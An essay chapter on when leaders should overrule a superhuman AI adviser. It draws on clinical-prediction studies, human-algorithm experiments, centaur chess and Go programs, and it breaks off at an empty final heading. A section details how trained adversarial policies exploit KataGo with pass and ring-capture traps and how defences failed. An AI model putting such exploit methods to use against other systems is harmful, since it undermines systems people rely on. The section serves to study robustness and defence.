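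Meehl also thought that people see broken legs far more often than they occur, and Grove and Meehl give a simple argument for this. Suppose a clinician and a formula make yes-or-no predictions about 100 patients and agree on 80 of them. They are equally accurate on those 80, so if the clinician were right about more than half of the other 20, the clinician would be more accurate overall. Studies show that clinicians usually aren't, so their departures from the formula must be wrong at least half the time. Clinicians overlook this because they think of the formula's mistakes they could have corrected and forget the mistakes they would have added.

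The professor's leg is a special case because both the injury and its effect are almost certain. Anyone can see the cast, and everybody knows that a person in a hip cast is unlikely to go out for the evening. A parole board that makes an exception because a prisoner seems to have changed can't be sure whether he has changed or how that would affect his later conduct.

A probability of 0.84 means odds of 5.25 to 1 that the professor will go to the cinema. A new fact makes him more likely to stay at home than to go only if it is more than 5.25 times as common among similar people who stay in as among those who go out. The cast easily meets that standard. A cold that is twice as common among those who stay in would lower the probability only to 0.72, so the sociologist should still expect him at the cinema. By the same test, if an adviser is right 95% of the time on a two-option choice, a private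 fact justifies overruling it only if that fact is more than 19 times as common when the advice is wrong as when it is right.

Grove and Meehl admit a gap in their argument, which is that most disagreements with a formula may have nothing to do with special facts. Suppose that 4 of the 20 disagreements involve real broken legs and the clinician is right about all of them. In the other 16, the clinician carelessly weighs facts the formula already contains and is right only 5 times. The clinician is then right 9 times out of 20, which is worse than the formula, but telling clinicians to ignore broken legs would make their results worse still. In that case, Grove and Meehl would advise making exceptions but setting a high threshold for them. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the question.

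### Four kinds of political knowledge

Secret diplomacy can produce definite facts that a leader knows and an adviser does not. In July 1971 President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, flew to Beijing for talks that most of the American government knew nothing about. An officer planning for a hostile China that month was using outdated information, as the Joint Chiefs were in 1962 when Kennedy hid his assurance about the Jupiter missiles from them. A president could share such a fact in one sentence, and withholds it only for fear that it will leak. Nixon's fear of leaks was reasonable. In December 1971 investigators found that a navy clerk on the National Security Council staff had been copying secret papers, which reached the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

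An AI adviser has no personal ties to journalists, but technicians may be able to read its records. If it also advises the generals, its advice to them might reveal the secret. A separate copy of the system that stored nothing would remove much of the risk, though the leader would still have to trust whoever promised that it kept no records.

A leader's personal reading of a foreign counterpart is much less like a broken leg. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. Margaret Thatcher met Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1984, a few months before he took power, and decided that she could do business with him. Both were convinced, but Thatcher was right and Chamberlain was disastrously wrong. A leader can tell the adviser what the other person said, how he reacted to a threat and what he seemed to care about.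 The feeling of conviction is harder to pass on, and Chamberlain's mistake is a reason not to give it much weight. Lack of time is a bigger obstacle than secrecy, since a leader may come out of a meeting or telephone call with minutes left to decide.

Leaders also learn what their allies and legislatures will tolerate from private conversations that military staff may never hear about. They could easily share most of this with an adviser, unless a foreign prime minister had spoken in confidence. This knowledge is also less reliable than leaders tend to assume. In March 2003 the Turkish parliament failed to approve the passage of American troops into Iraq, although Turkey's government had asked it to. In August 2013 David Cameron, the British prime minister, asked the House of Commons to support military action in Syria in principle and lost by 285 votes to 272. An adviser that had studied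 every member's record might well have predicted the vote better than he did.

The last kind of private knowledge concerns the leader's own future choices. Robert McNamara wrote in 1983 that he had privately urged both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that he believed they had agreed. NATO's official strategy depended on being ready to use them first. A planner who believed the strategy might have recommended holding a position that only nuclear weapons could save. But a president who told planners he would never use them first would have risked weakening the threat meant to deter the Soviet Union. Leaders also misjudge their own future behaviour. A leader who is sure in January that she will never send ground troops may send them in June, and an adviser that knew the history of such promises might predict her choice better than she could.

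### Asking again

When a leader can tell the adviser what she knows, she has reason to do so and ask for new advice before deciding whether to overrule it. Suppose an adviser recommends an air strike from an allied base, and the leader has just heard in confidence that the ally will withdraw permission. If she cancels the strike and orders a blockade, she relies on her own judgment to work out everything that follows from the news. If she tells the adviser, it can check whether another base would do, whether the blockade needs the same ally's ports, and what else in the plan has changed.

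Sharing evidence also helps because a recommendation alone does not show how close the decision was. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare disease that neither a doctor nor an AI system can diagnose confidently enough to justify treatment, because each has only part of the evidence. A surprise attack could present the same problem. Suppose the chance of an attack this week is normally 1 in 100, and the government will mobilise if it rises above 50%. The adviser has satellite evidence that multiplies the odds by 12, which raises the chance to about 11%, so it recommends against mobilising. The leader has a private warning from a foreign president that would also multiply the odds by 12. Her warning alone gives about 11% too, so she agrees with the adviser. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise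 the chance to about 59%. The leader and the adviser can discover that the country should mobilise only if they pool their evidence.

A leader who can't reveal a fact can often ask what the adviser would recommend if it were true. Kennedy could have asked the Chiefs whether they would still attack on Monday if the Soviets were likely to accept a trade, without mentioning that he was about to offer one. A shrewd adviser might guess the secret from the question, so it would be safer to ask about several possibilities at once.

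People tend to lose faith in experts who change their advice. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) call this a dilemma for experts, because citizens take consistent advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign that the expert knows little. In their experiments, though, people became substantially more willing to follow advice when it came from an algorithm. Perhaps an AI adviser could change its recommendation in response to new facts and lose less trust than a general would, although heads of government may react differently from ordinary citizens.

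In the remaining cases, the leader's knowledge is decisive and she has no time or safe way to share it or ask about it. She is clearly right to overrule the adviser in these cases. Often she only needs to delay the action with a veto until she can explain herself, unless waiting is dangerous.

### How people use what only they know

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested how well people handle such knowledge. Participants in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products. They could see an algorithm's predictions, and they sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They would have done best to stay close to the algorithm when they knew nothing extra and to move away from it when they did. Instead, they tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving each about the same weight every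 time. The researchers found that this "naïve advice-weighting" increased prediction errors by 20–61%.

People who always settle halfway between an adviser's forecast and their own adjust too much when their private information is minor and too little when it is decisive. Suppose an adviser forecasts that an ally will send 20,000 troops to a joint operation. In one case, the ally's prime minister has privately told the leader that his cabinet has set a firm limit of 4,000. Settling halfway between the two figures gives 12,000, which is far above the limit. In another case, she has heard only that one of his ministers is unhappy, which justifies lowering the forecast by about 1,000. Her own estimate is 12,000, because she is worse than the adviser at judging what the ally's army can spare, so settling halfway lowers the forecast by 4,000.

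| What the leader has heard | Adviser's forecast | Leader's own estimate | Halfway | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cabinet's limit | 20,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| One unhappy minister | 20,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 | 19,000 |

After hearing about the limit, she still plans for 8,000 soldiers who will never arrive. After hearing about the minister, she compromises and is wrong by 3,000, when accepting the forecast would have left her wrong by only 1,000. In both cases she should have started from 20,000 and asked how much her news changed it. With a yes-or-no decision, the same habit would lead her to override good advice for weak reasons and to follow the advice when she had a strong reason to override it.

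Balakrishnan and colleagues found two ways to reduce the problem. Telling people which facts the algorithm had used cut their errors by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it used them. In another experiment, encouraging participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked cut errors by 34%. Both methods would be easy to use in a briefing. The adviser could list the information behind its recommendation, and the leader could check what is missing from the list before forming a view of the whole question.

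*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) takes the idea further by leaving the final prediction to the algorithm. It proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust for information that only they have, instead of asking for their own forecast, and proves that this gives more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error. The example of the ally's troops shows why. A leader's complete forecast includes all her mistakes about the ally's army, while her adjustment for the unhappy minister includes only her mistakes about the minister.

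Seeing an AI system's reasoning can make people use their own knowledge less. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people predict which job applicants an employer would hire, with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 applicants, participants and the AI both knew only each applicant's education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a personality score, which counted for more than either education or experience, and the researchers told them plainly that the AI did not have it. Participants made their predictions once alone and once after seeing the AI's advice.

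The personality score raised accuracy by 18 percentage points among participants who saw only the AI's recommendation, and by 15 points among those who also read a long version of its reasoning. Those who read the reasoning agreed with the AI 82% of the time, compared with 77% for the others. A short version of the reasoning had nearly the same effect as the long one. So people used what they knew, but those who read the AI's reasoning used it less than they should have, even though they knew the reasoning left out the most important fact. A superhuman adviser's reasoning would presumably be more persuasive than Gemini's. But the participants weren't experts, and they couldn't tell the AI about the missing score and ask it to reconsider.

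In other experiments people gave their own information too much weight. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026) had people learn from balls drawn from an urn, some by themselves and some by a partner. Participants gave the partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched the draws, so distrust of the partner's reports can't explain the result. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people who had an AI's help with fact-checking responded too little to its confident predictions, more because they overrated the accuracy of their own information than because they underrated the AI. These results fit with the hiring experiment if people give their own knowledge a middling weight whatever it is worth, which would be too much for a draw from an urn and too little for the most important fact about a job applicant.

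In the fact-checking study, the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where its confidence was high and let people decide the uncertain ones after seeing its prediction. This policy would be risky for a leader with real private knowledge. If an AI adviser has no information about a secret negotiation, its confidence in a plan won't fall when the negotiation makes that plan obsolete, so its confidence may be highest when the leader should step in.

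In a more encouraging study by Kamijo and colleagues, participants did not do worse overall when they had private information, because it helped them filter out incorrect advice.

### An adviser that has read everything

A military AI could plausibly have access to diplomatic cables, intercepted calls and records of the leader's own meetings, and so know much of what she learns from allies and legislators, as well as the facts behind her impressions of foreign leaders. Amin and colleagues model a human and an AI that draw on a common pool of sources. As the AI takes in more of the sources open to it, the share of its information that the human already has stays roughly constant. The total amount they have in common therefore grows, leaving less that only the leader knows, until she can add only information the AI cannot get.

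Wide access would also make the leader more likely to count evidence twice, because she and the adviser may have read the same report. Suppose an intercepted message triples the odds of an attack, and the adviser, having allowed for it, puts the chance at 60%. A leader who has also read the message and treats it as separate evidence will triple the odds again and arrive at 82%. Amin and colleagues show that when the two sides share most of their information, this error can do so much damage that giving the person the AI's advice is never the best arrangement. It is better to let the person decide alone while the AI is weak, and to let the AI decide alone once it is strong. Their result assumes that people always count shared evidence twice, but a leader could avoid the mistake more easily if she could see which reports the adviser had used.

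Even an adviser with very wide access to government information might not know everything the leader knows. Governments divide secrets among separate groups of officials so that one leak can't expose everything, and they may be reluctant to put all their secrets into one system. Some conversations also leave almost no record. In Helsinki in 2018, President Trump talked with Vladimir Putin for about two hours with only their interpreters in the room. Records also can't include decisions the leader has not yet made, though the adviser could ask her what she would do if the first strike failed.

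## Chess teams of humans and engines

A leader who knows nothing that the adviser doesn't could still improve on its advice by noticing its mistakes. Chess players have tried to do this since the late 1990s with programs called *engines*, which later became far stronger than any human. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. In some competitions, a human and one or more engines play as a team, called a *centaur*, and the human decides each move. Every game has a clear result, so it is easier to see whether the human helped than it is in war.

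### Advanced Chess and the freestyle tournaments

In 1998 Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. Each player used a computer with a program of his choice and a database of several million games. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled that he no longer had to worry about tactical blunders and could concentrate on strategy, though he had little time to consult the machine. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but this match ended 3–3. He concluded that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

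Ten games are too few to prove that. The programs of 1998 were also not clearly better than Kasparov, who drew matches against two commercial programs as late as 2003. The match suggests that good advice can narrow the gap between a stronger and a weaker player, but it provides little evidence about overruling a superior adviser.

Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* ran eight online freestyle tournaments, known as the PAL/CSS tournaments, which were open to humans, engines and centaurs (teams of humans and engines). *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs consistently came first, although the engines were already stronger than any human. In Kasparov's account of the 2005 event, Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American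 amateurs with three computers won the event, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers.

Kasparov attributed this to the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into particular positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. One surprising winner is weak evidence for a general rule, but Shoresh and Loewenstein cite a 2022 study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch that points the same way. It found that players' results in ordinary tournaments did not match their results as centaurs. If that holds outside chess, a leader might not need to be a great strategist to use an AI adviser well.

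Centaurs could also easily test their overrides. A player who disliked the engine's first choice could try another move on the computer, see what followed, and drop the idea if it lost a piece. This reduced false overrides, because most of the bad ideas never reached the board. In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, by contrast, people saw the AI's output and then decided. A leader could ask an AI adviser to look for flaws in their own alternative before choosing it, though nobody can play out a war on a computer as reliably as a chess position.

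### How good were the teams' moves?

Tournament results alone don't show how much the human contributed to a human-engine team's success, so Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, graded the moves. They used 129 games from the finals of three freestyle tournaments in 2007–08 and 84 games that leading engines of that period played against each other. Rybka 3, a slightly later engine, evaluated every reasonable move in each position. A statistical model then estimated an Elo rating from the moves players chose and how much value those moves lost. On the Elo scale, the best humans reach about 2800, and a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.

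| Games | Rating, all moves | Rating, moves up to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Freestyle teams, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

The freestyle teams were rated 121 points above the engines of their day, which gives the teams an expected score of about 67%. But the engines' games often ran well past move 60, and the engines' rating rose when the researchers left out the later moves. That cut the teams' lead to 56 points, or an expected score of about 58%, and made the lead less statistically certain.

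By 2013 engines alone were rated almost as high as the old teams, and Regan and colleagues concluded that the teams' advantage "does not survive to today". The ratings don't quite establish this, because a human with a 2013 engine might still have played better than the engine alone. A 2014 freestyle tournament organised by InfinityChess tested this more directly. In a preliminary analysis, Regan and colleagues found no sign that its teams played better than the engines of the time.

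Even the earlier lead is open to doubt. Many of the freestyle teams had used older versions of Rybka, so Rybka 3 may have favoured moves like theirs. Regan had already raised this problem in a web study, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which used a different engine, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 freestyle performances and about as many by engines. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 best performances when he counted how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best, but slightly fewer than half of the best when he measured the average size of their errors. The teams could also use several computers at once, while the engines in the 2014 comparison ran on one processor core each, though those engines had more time to calculate. The humans probably added something in those years, but not much.

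The humans had a clearer effect on the style of play. Freestyle games more often reached positions with only one good move. The model predicted that a player rated 3050 would find the engine's first choice in 65% of the freestyle positions, against about 60% of the positions from engines' games. Regan and colleagues inferred that human oversight brought games to a crisis earlier than engines playing alone would have, since engines tended to wait and keep several good options open. A leader with the same habits would bring a confrontation to a crisis sooner than the AI adviser recommended. Kennedy did the opposite in 1962, when he overruled his advisers to keep his options open.

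### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, so its world championships have become contests between teams of humans and engines. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. Much later, Aleksandr Dronov won the 29th with only three wins and 13 draws, according to the table in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*.

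The 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship final ran from 2020 to 2022, and 119 of its 136 games ended in draws. One player lost 13 of the other 17, according to a forum post, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. A poster in a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, checked about two of those losses and found that the final positions were even, so the player may have lost for reasons unrelated to chess. The American Jon Edwards won the title on tie-breaks with 14 draws and two wins, one of which came from an opponent's clerical error.

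*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) lists 126 draws and ten wins in the 33rd final, which ended in August 2025. All ten wins resulted from Dronov's sudden death during the event, so nobody won a game by playing better. Ten players shared the title. A year later, Tani (2026) reported that players in the 34th final had finished 54% of their games, "unfortunately all in draws!"

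The most likely explanation for the draws is that engines now rarely make a losing mistake, which leaves a human partner almost nothing to correct. As calculated earlier, overrides can raise accuracy by at most 1 − p, and here p is close to 1. The draws also suggest that the humans seldom do harm, presumably because they check their ideas with an engine first. But we can't tell from these games whether a human still adds anything, because both sides are centaurs. Testing that would require matches between centaurs and engines playing alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classified 84 groups of chess studies published since 2023 and found that collaboration between humans and AI was among the less explored topics.

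Edwards makes the best case for a human contribution. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes a game in which the engines of the time recommended castling, which kept him a pawn ahead. He saw that this was a mistake, because his opponent could then block the pawn's advance and be certain of a draw. He moved a rook instead and reached a winning ending that was too many moves ahead for the engines to find. In another game, in 2017, he prepared a new move that seemed to lose a piece, and an engine confirmed that it worked. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position a month later and chose a different move.

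In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) calls his new moves and long manoeuvres "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He chose what the engine should examine and used it to check whether his ideas were sound. Most of his examples are of this kind rather than simple vetoes or substitutions. Kasparov admired a similar approach in the amateurs of 2005.

But both of those games come from what he calls the "pre-neural net days", before players like him relied on engines that use neural networks to judge positions, and he says everything has changed since then. He thinks the main hope left for a human is slow manoeuvring in positions where the pawns have locked together. He tried this in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov and took 37 moves to provoke one pawn advance. He would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move to provoke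 the next, but a player can claim a draw after 50 such moves. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves. According to The Spectator Australia, he spent thousands of hours trying to win one game in that final and failed.

Other people doubt that the humans matter at all. Nickel (2025) says in *Not all draws are the same* that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are drawn. One reader replied that computers were now playing each other and that correspondence chess was no longer necessary. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, was about to start a tournament in which a player who is ahead in material when a game is drawn gets three points and the opponent gets one. If the same people keep finishing ahead under this scoring without having better computers, that would be some evidence that their judgment still matters.

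### Simulated teams

Shoresh and Loewenstein used only programs to study the choice between human and machine moves. Maia, which was trained only on human games and played like a strong club player, stood in for the human. It played as a team with Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself, in 1,000 games against Stockfish. The team played any move that both programs chose, and a selector decided between their two moves when they disagreed. In the first test Maia and Leela were about equally strong, so neither was superhuman. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

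| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Team, with a strong engine as selector | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team, with a selector trained on game results | 0.54 |
| Team, with an "oracle" as selector | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves, but as a selector it raised the team's score only to 0.50. It rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela had to play it. Lincoln's plan to trap Jackson in the Shenandoah Valley had a similar flaw, because it needed faster troops than he had. The trained selector was given only the position, not the two suggested moves. It had learned which kinds of position suited which partner, and this helped the team more than the engine's greater skill at chess.

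The researchers then kept Maia but replaced Leela with three stronger versions, and strengthened the opponent to match. With the weakest version, both the engine and the trained selector still produced a team better than Leela alone. With the two stronger versions, only the oracle produced a better team. The oracle seldom chose Maia's move, so the gain probably came from a few important decisions, which are hard for any other selector to find.

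The oracle's success shows that a much weaker player sometimes has the better move, but not that a human could tell when. At each disagreement, the oracle played out the rest of the game after each of the two moves, with full knowledge of how Stockfish would reply, and chose the move that led to the better result. To do the same, a leader would have to know how the enemy would respond to every option, and would then have little need for an adviser. Such knowledge would also help in choosing between almost any two players' moves, so much of the gain may have nothing to do with human judgment.

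A person can't easily copy the trained selector either, because it learned from the results of a great many games with the same partners and opponent. The experiment included no humans, which could also make its results too pessimistic, because the human in a real centaur team can explore a position with the engine and find a third move that neither had suggested.

### What chess leaves out

The rules of chess define success in advance. Clemenceau, by contrast, had to weigh a frontier on the Rhine against an alliance, and no engine could have determined which he should value more. Chess players can also see the whole position. Kasparov calls chess a "100 percent information game" and contrasts it with poker, where players conceal their cards and bluff. A chess player therefore never has a secret warning or a private promise that would justify ignoring the engine, so the disappearance of the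 centaurs' advantage is not evidence about leaders who do have such knowledge.

The rules of chess are also exact, so an engine can practise on millions of games that are just like real matches. An AI military adviser would have to work from uncertain information about the enemy. It could be better than every general and still make far more mistakes than Stockfish does, so a leader would have more mistakes to catch.

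An engine also has no aim except to win the game. When Edwards checked an idea with one, he had to consider that it might have miscalculated, but not that it might be trying to make him lose. If it had been, consulting it would have made his play worse.

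## Go programs and advice that humans cannot follow

A centaur chess player who doubts an engine's move can often see its purpose by playing out the moves that follow. When programs overtook human Go players, their moves were harder to understand. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Games often last more than 200 moves, and the purpose of an early stone may not become clear until much later. A leader could similarly have to accept or reject a superhuman adviser's war plan without being able to follow the reasons for it.

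### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo won the first game. On move 37 of the second, it placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, a familiar move called a shoulder hit, but farther from the edge of the board than professionals would normally play it. According to a comment in the LessWrong forum thread *what was so great about move 37*, the commentators first suspected a misclick, then said they didn't understand the move, then said it was known to be bad, and eventually accepted it. The commenter also wrote that people normally treat a commentator's judgment as final because nobody stronger is present to correct it.

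Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply to move 37, and he lost the game. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) quotes him as saying he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities, but the move convinced him it was creative. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate strong human players from about 30 million of their moves, then improved by playing against itself. When the engineers looked into the program, they estimated that a human would have played move 37 about once in 10,000 times, which measures how unusual the move was but not how good.

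The move has since become famous. VietNamNet's *Trí tuệ nhân tạo đã thông minh đến mức nào* (2026) says that it turned the game around, and that about 100 moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. An Younggil, a professional who reviewed the game at the time, admired the move too, but he called Lee's reply "exquisite" and thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. The game is therefore good evidence that the commentators were wrong to call the move a blunder, but weaker evidence that the move won the game.

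An adviser can outdo people only by sometimes choosing what they would not, so some of its best advice will look odd. Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time, and its advice looks bizarre to the leader in 20% of the cases where it is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. A bizarre recommendation is still about 90% likely to be right. If the leader rejected everything bizarre, h/f would be 2, but it would need to be 19 for an adviser this good. These rates are invented, and we can't estimate real ones from move 37, because people remember it for having worked. A fair estimate would need a count of all the strange moves AlphaGo made, including the bad ones.

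### Winning by a little

Late in the same game, AlphaGo played a move that seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators called it a blatant mistake. AlphaGo made several moves that looked slack in this way. A win by half a point counts the same in Go as a win by 50, so its designers had it maximise its probability of winning, whatever the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by one and a half points over an 80% chance of winning by 20. An suggested that a slack-looking move from AlphaGo might be better understood as "a declaration of victory".

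The commentators had judged the moves by the wrong standard, but a leader who made the same complaint about a war plan could be right, because the margin of victory usually matters in war. Suppose one plan has a 99% chance of holding a border but leaves the enemy's army intact, while another has an 80% chance of both holding the border and destroying that army. An adviser that counts only whether the border holds will recommend the first plan. The leader should prefer the second if they count losing the border as zero and value the bigger victory at least 25% more than the smaller one. As with unequal stakes, the leader could first ask the adviser to take the margin into account. KataGo, a later Go program, already estimates both the chance of winning and the expected margin in points, according to International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With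 4.5-Point Win* (2026).

### Move 78

Lee lost the third game as well. AlphaGo was ahead in the fourth when Lee wedged a stone between its groups in the centre on move 78. Google put the chance of a human playing this move at 1 in 10,000 too. Gu Li, another leading professional, called it a divine move and said he had not foreseen it. Google DeepMind says it is nicknamed "God's Touch".

Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that AlphaGo made a mistake on the next move but still estimated its chance of winning at 70%. Its estimate collapsed only at move 87, after which it played a run of very bad moves and later resigned. Professionals thought these moves looked bad, and they were, so observers could not tell AlphaGo's good ideas from its poor ones by how odd the moves looked. The falling estimate would have warned an observer about the worst moves, but too late to prevent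 the original mistake.

David Ormerod, who analysed the games for the website Go Game Guru, suspected that AlphaGo's weakness lay in how it searched ahead. It could not examine every continuation, so it concentrated on the promising ones and might discard a line that turned out to matter. If he is right, such a program is most likely to be unprepared for an opponent's very unusual moves.

AlphaGo also made what DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called a "bad mistake" early in the fifth game, though it recovered and won. The professional Michael Redmond speculated that it had missed a standard sequence that human players learn to recognise but that is long and hard to work out from scratch. So a person with a veto over AlphaGo's moves might have caught at least one error, even though the program was stronger than any human. But Redmond was a top-ranked professional, and few presidents have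 comparable expertise in war.

### A trap that amateurs can avoid

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a far worse weakness in KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. An ordinary Go program learns by playing against itself, but the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy to predict its replies. It therefore learned where KataGo went wrong rather than how to play well.

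The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It worked only when KataGo did little or no searching, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against the protected version, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones, and losing so many at once lost it the game.

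Searching more positions per move made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which already made KataGo much stronger than the best humans. With a million positions per move, the adversary won 82% of 50 games. With ten million, it won 72%, though KataGo would then need more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

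Yet the adversary played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. For most of a typical game against the adversary, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99%. It often stayed that high until one move before KataGo lost the ring, so an adviser's stated confidence would not have helped a leader here.

People could use the trap too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. He won more than 90% of the games. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes a July 2026 match in which Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with more conventional play but needed a two-stone head start.

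### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers had it begin a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the trap was already under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions per move.

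Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developers' own method, which by then had run for much longer. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new program with a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each defence.

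| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on trap positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on trap positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Two adversaries produced the results for the arms race. The one that won 81% of games at the low setting had used less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat, but it won only 4% when that program examined about 4,000 positions per move. So the defences made attacks harder without stopping them. Most of the new adversaries used variations on the ring. The one in the first row used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and the rules then forbade it to take one back.

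Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any fixed attack took little computing. In the arms race, finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much computing as defending did. A larger collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, and versions of KataGo trained since mid-2024 may be harder to beat than the ones they tested.

Five other strong programs had the same flaw. The researchers suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program plays only against copies of itself and so gets little practice with shapes it would not normally build. A leader who consulted a second AI adviser trained in the same way might therefore get the same mistaken advice.

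### What a track record is worth

When nobody can follow an adviser's reasons, the most obvious alternative is to judge it by its past results. If an adviser has made no disastrous errors in n independent decisions, a statistical rule of thumb lets us be about 95% confident that its rate of such errors is below 3/n. After 300 decisions without a disastrous error, the rate is probably below 1%. No general has made 300 comparable strategic decisions, but an AI adviser might make that many in exercises.

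The rule works only if future decisions resemble past ones. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and studied with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they did. KataGo earned its record against opponents who were trying to play good Go. Its chance of winning fell from near certainty to about 3% against an opponent who was looking for its blind spot. The accuracy p in the earlier arithmetic therefore depends on the opponent as well as the adviser, and an enemy would try to lower it.

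An enemy would find this harder than the researchers did, because the researchers could run KataGo as often as they liked, while an army would try to keep its adviser secret. An adversary trained only on KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. But people who understood the trick could adapt it to other programs, including ones whose code was not public, and an enemy might practise on a stolen copy or a similar system. An attacker also has far more options to try in war than in Go. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because its narrow set of legal moves should have made a program easier to defend.

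The commentators' objection to move 37 was different in kind from the one a spectator could have made as KataGo lost its ring. In Seoul, they objected that good players don't play there, which is a rule of thumb that a better player may have reason to break. Someone watching KataGo could say that White would capture the ring in a few moves if Black did nothing, and could check this by counting the empty points around it. A spectator who had learned from move 37 to distrust his own alarm might still have sat quietly, since KataGo's estimated chance of winning was 99%.

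A leader can apply the same distinction. "The plan sends the supplies through a port that the enemy can close on the second day" is a much better reason to overrule a superhuman adviser than "No army has ever attacked that way", because the staff can work out the consequences of losing the port without understanding the rest of the plan. The leader should raise the objection with the adviser before overruling it, but should not simply accept a reassurance, since KataGo's own estimate was wrong.

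Known traps can justify overrides even when the adviser is very good. Suppose an adviser is right 99% of the time and half of its errors come from one kind of trap. The staff recognise nine out of ten of these traps and raise a false alarm over one good recommendation in 1,000. Then h is 0.45 and f is 0.001, so the ratio is 450, well above the required 99. With two options, overriding only on those alarms raises accuracy from 99% to about 99.35%, which removes roughly a third of the errors. A government would have to pay people to find these traps by attacking its own adviser, and keep paying them as the adviser changed.

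### Can people learn to follow such advice?

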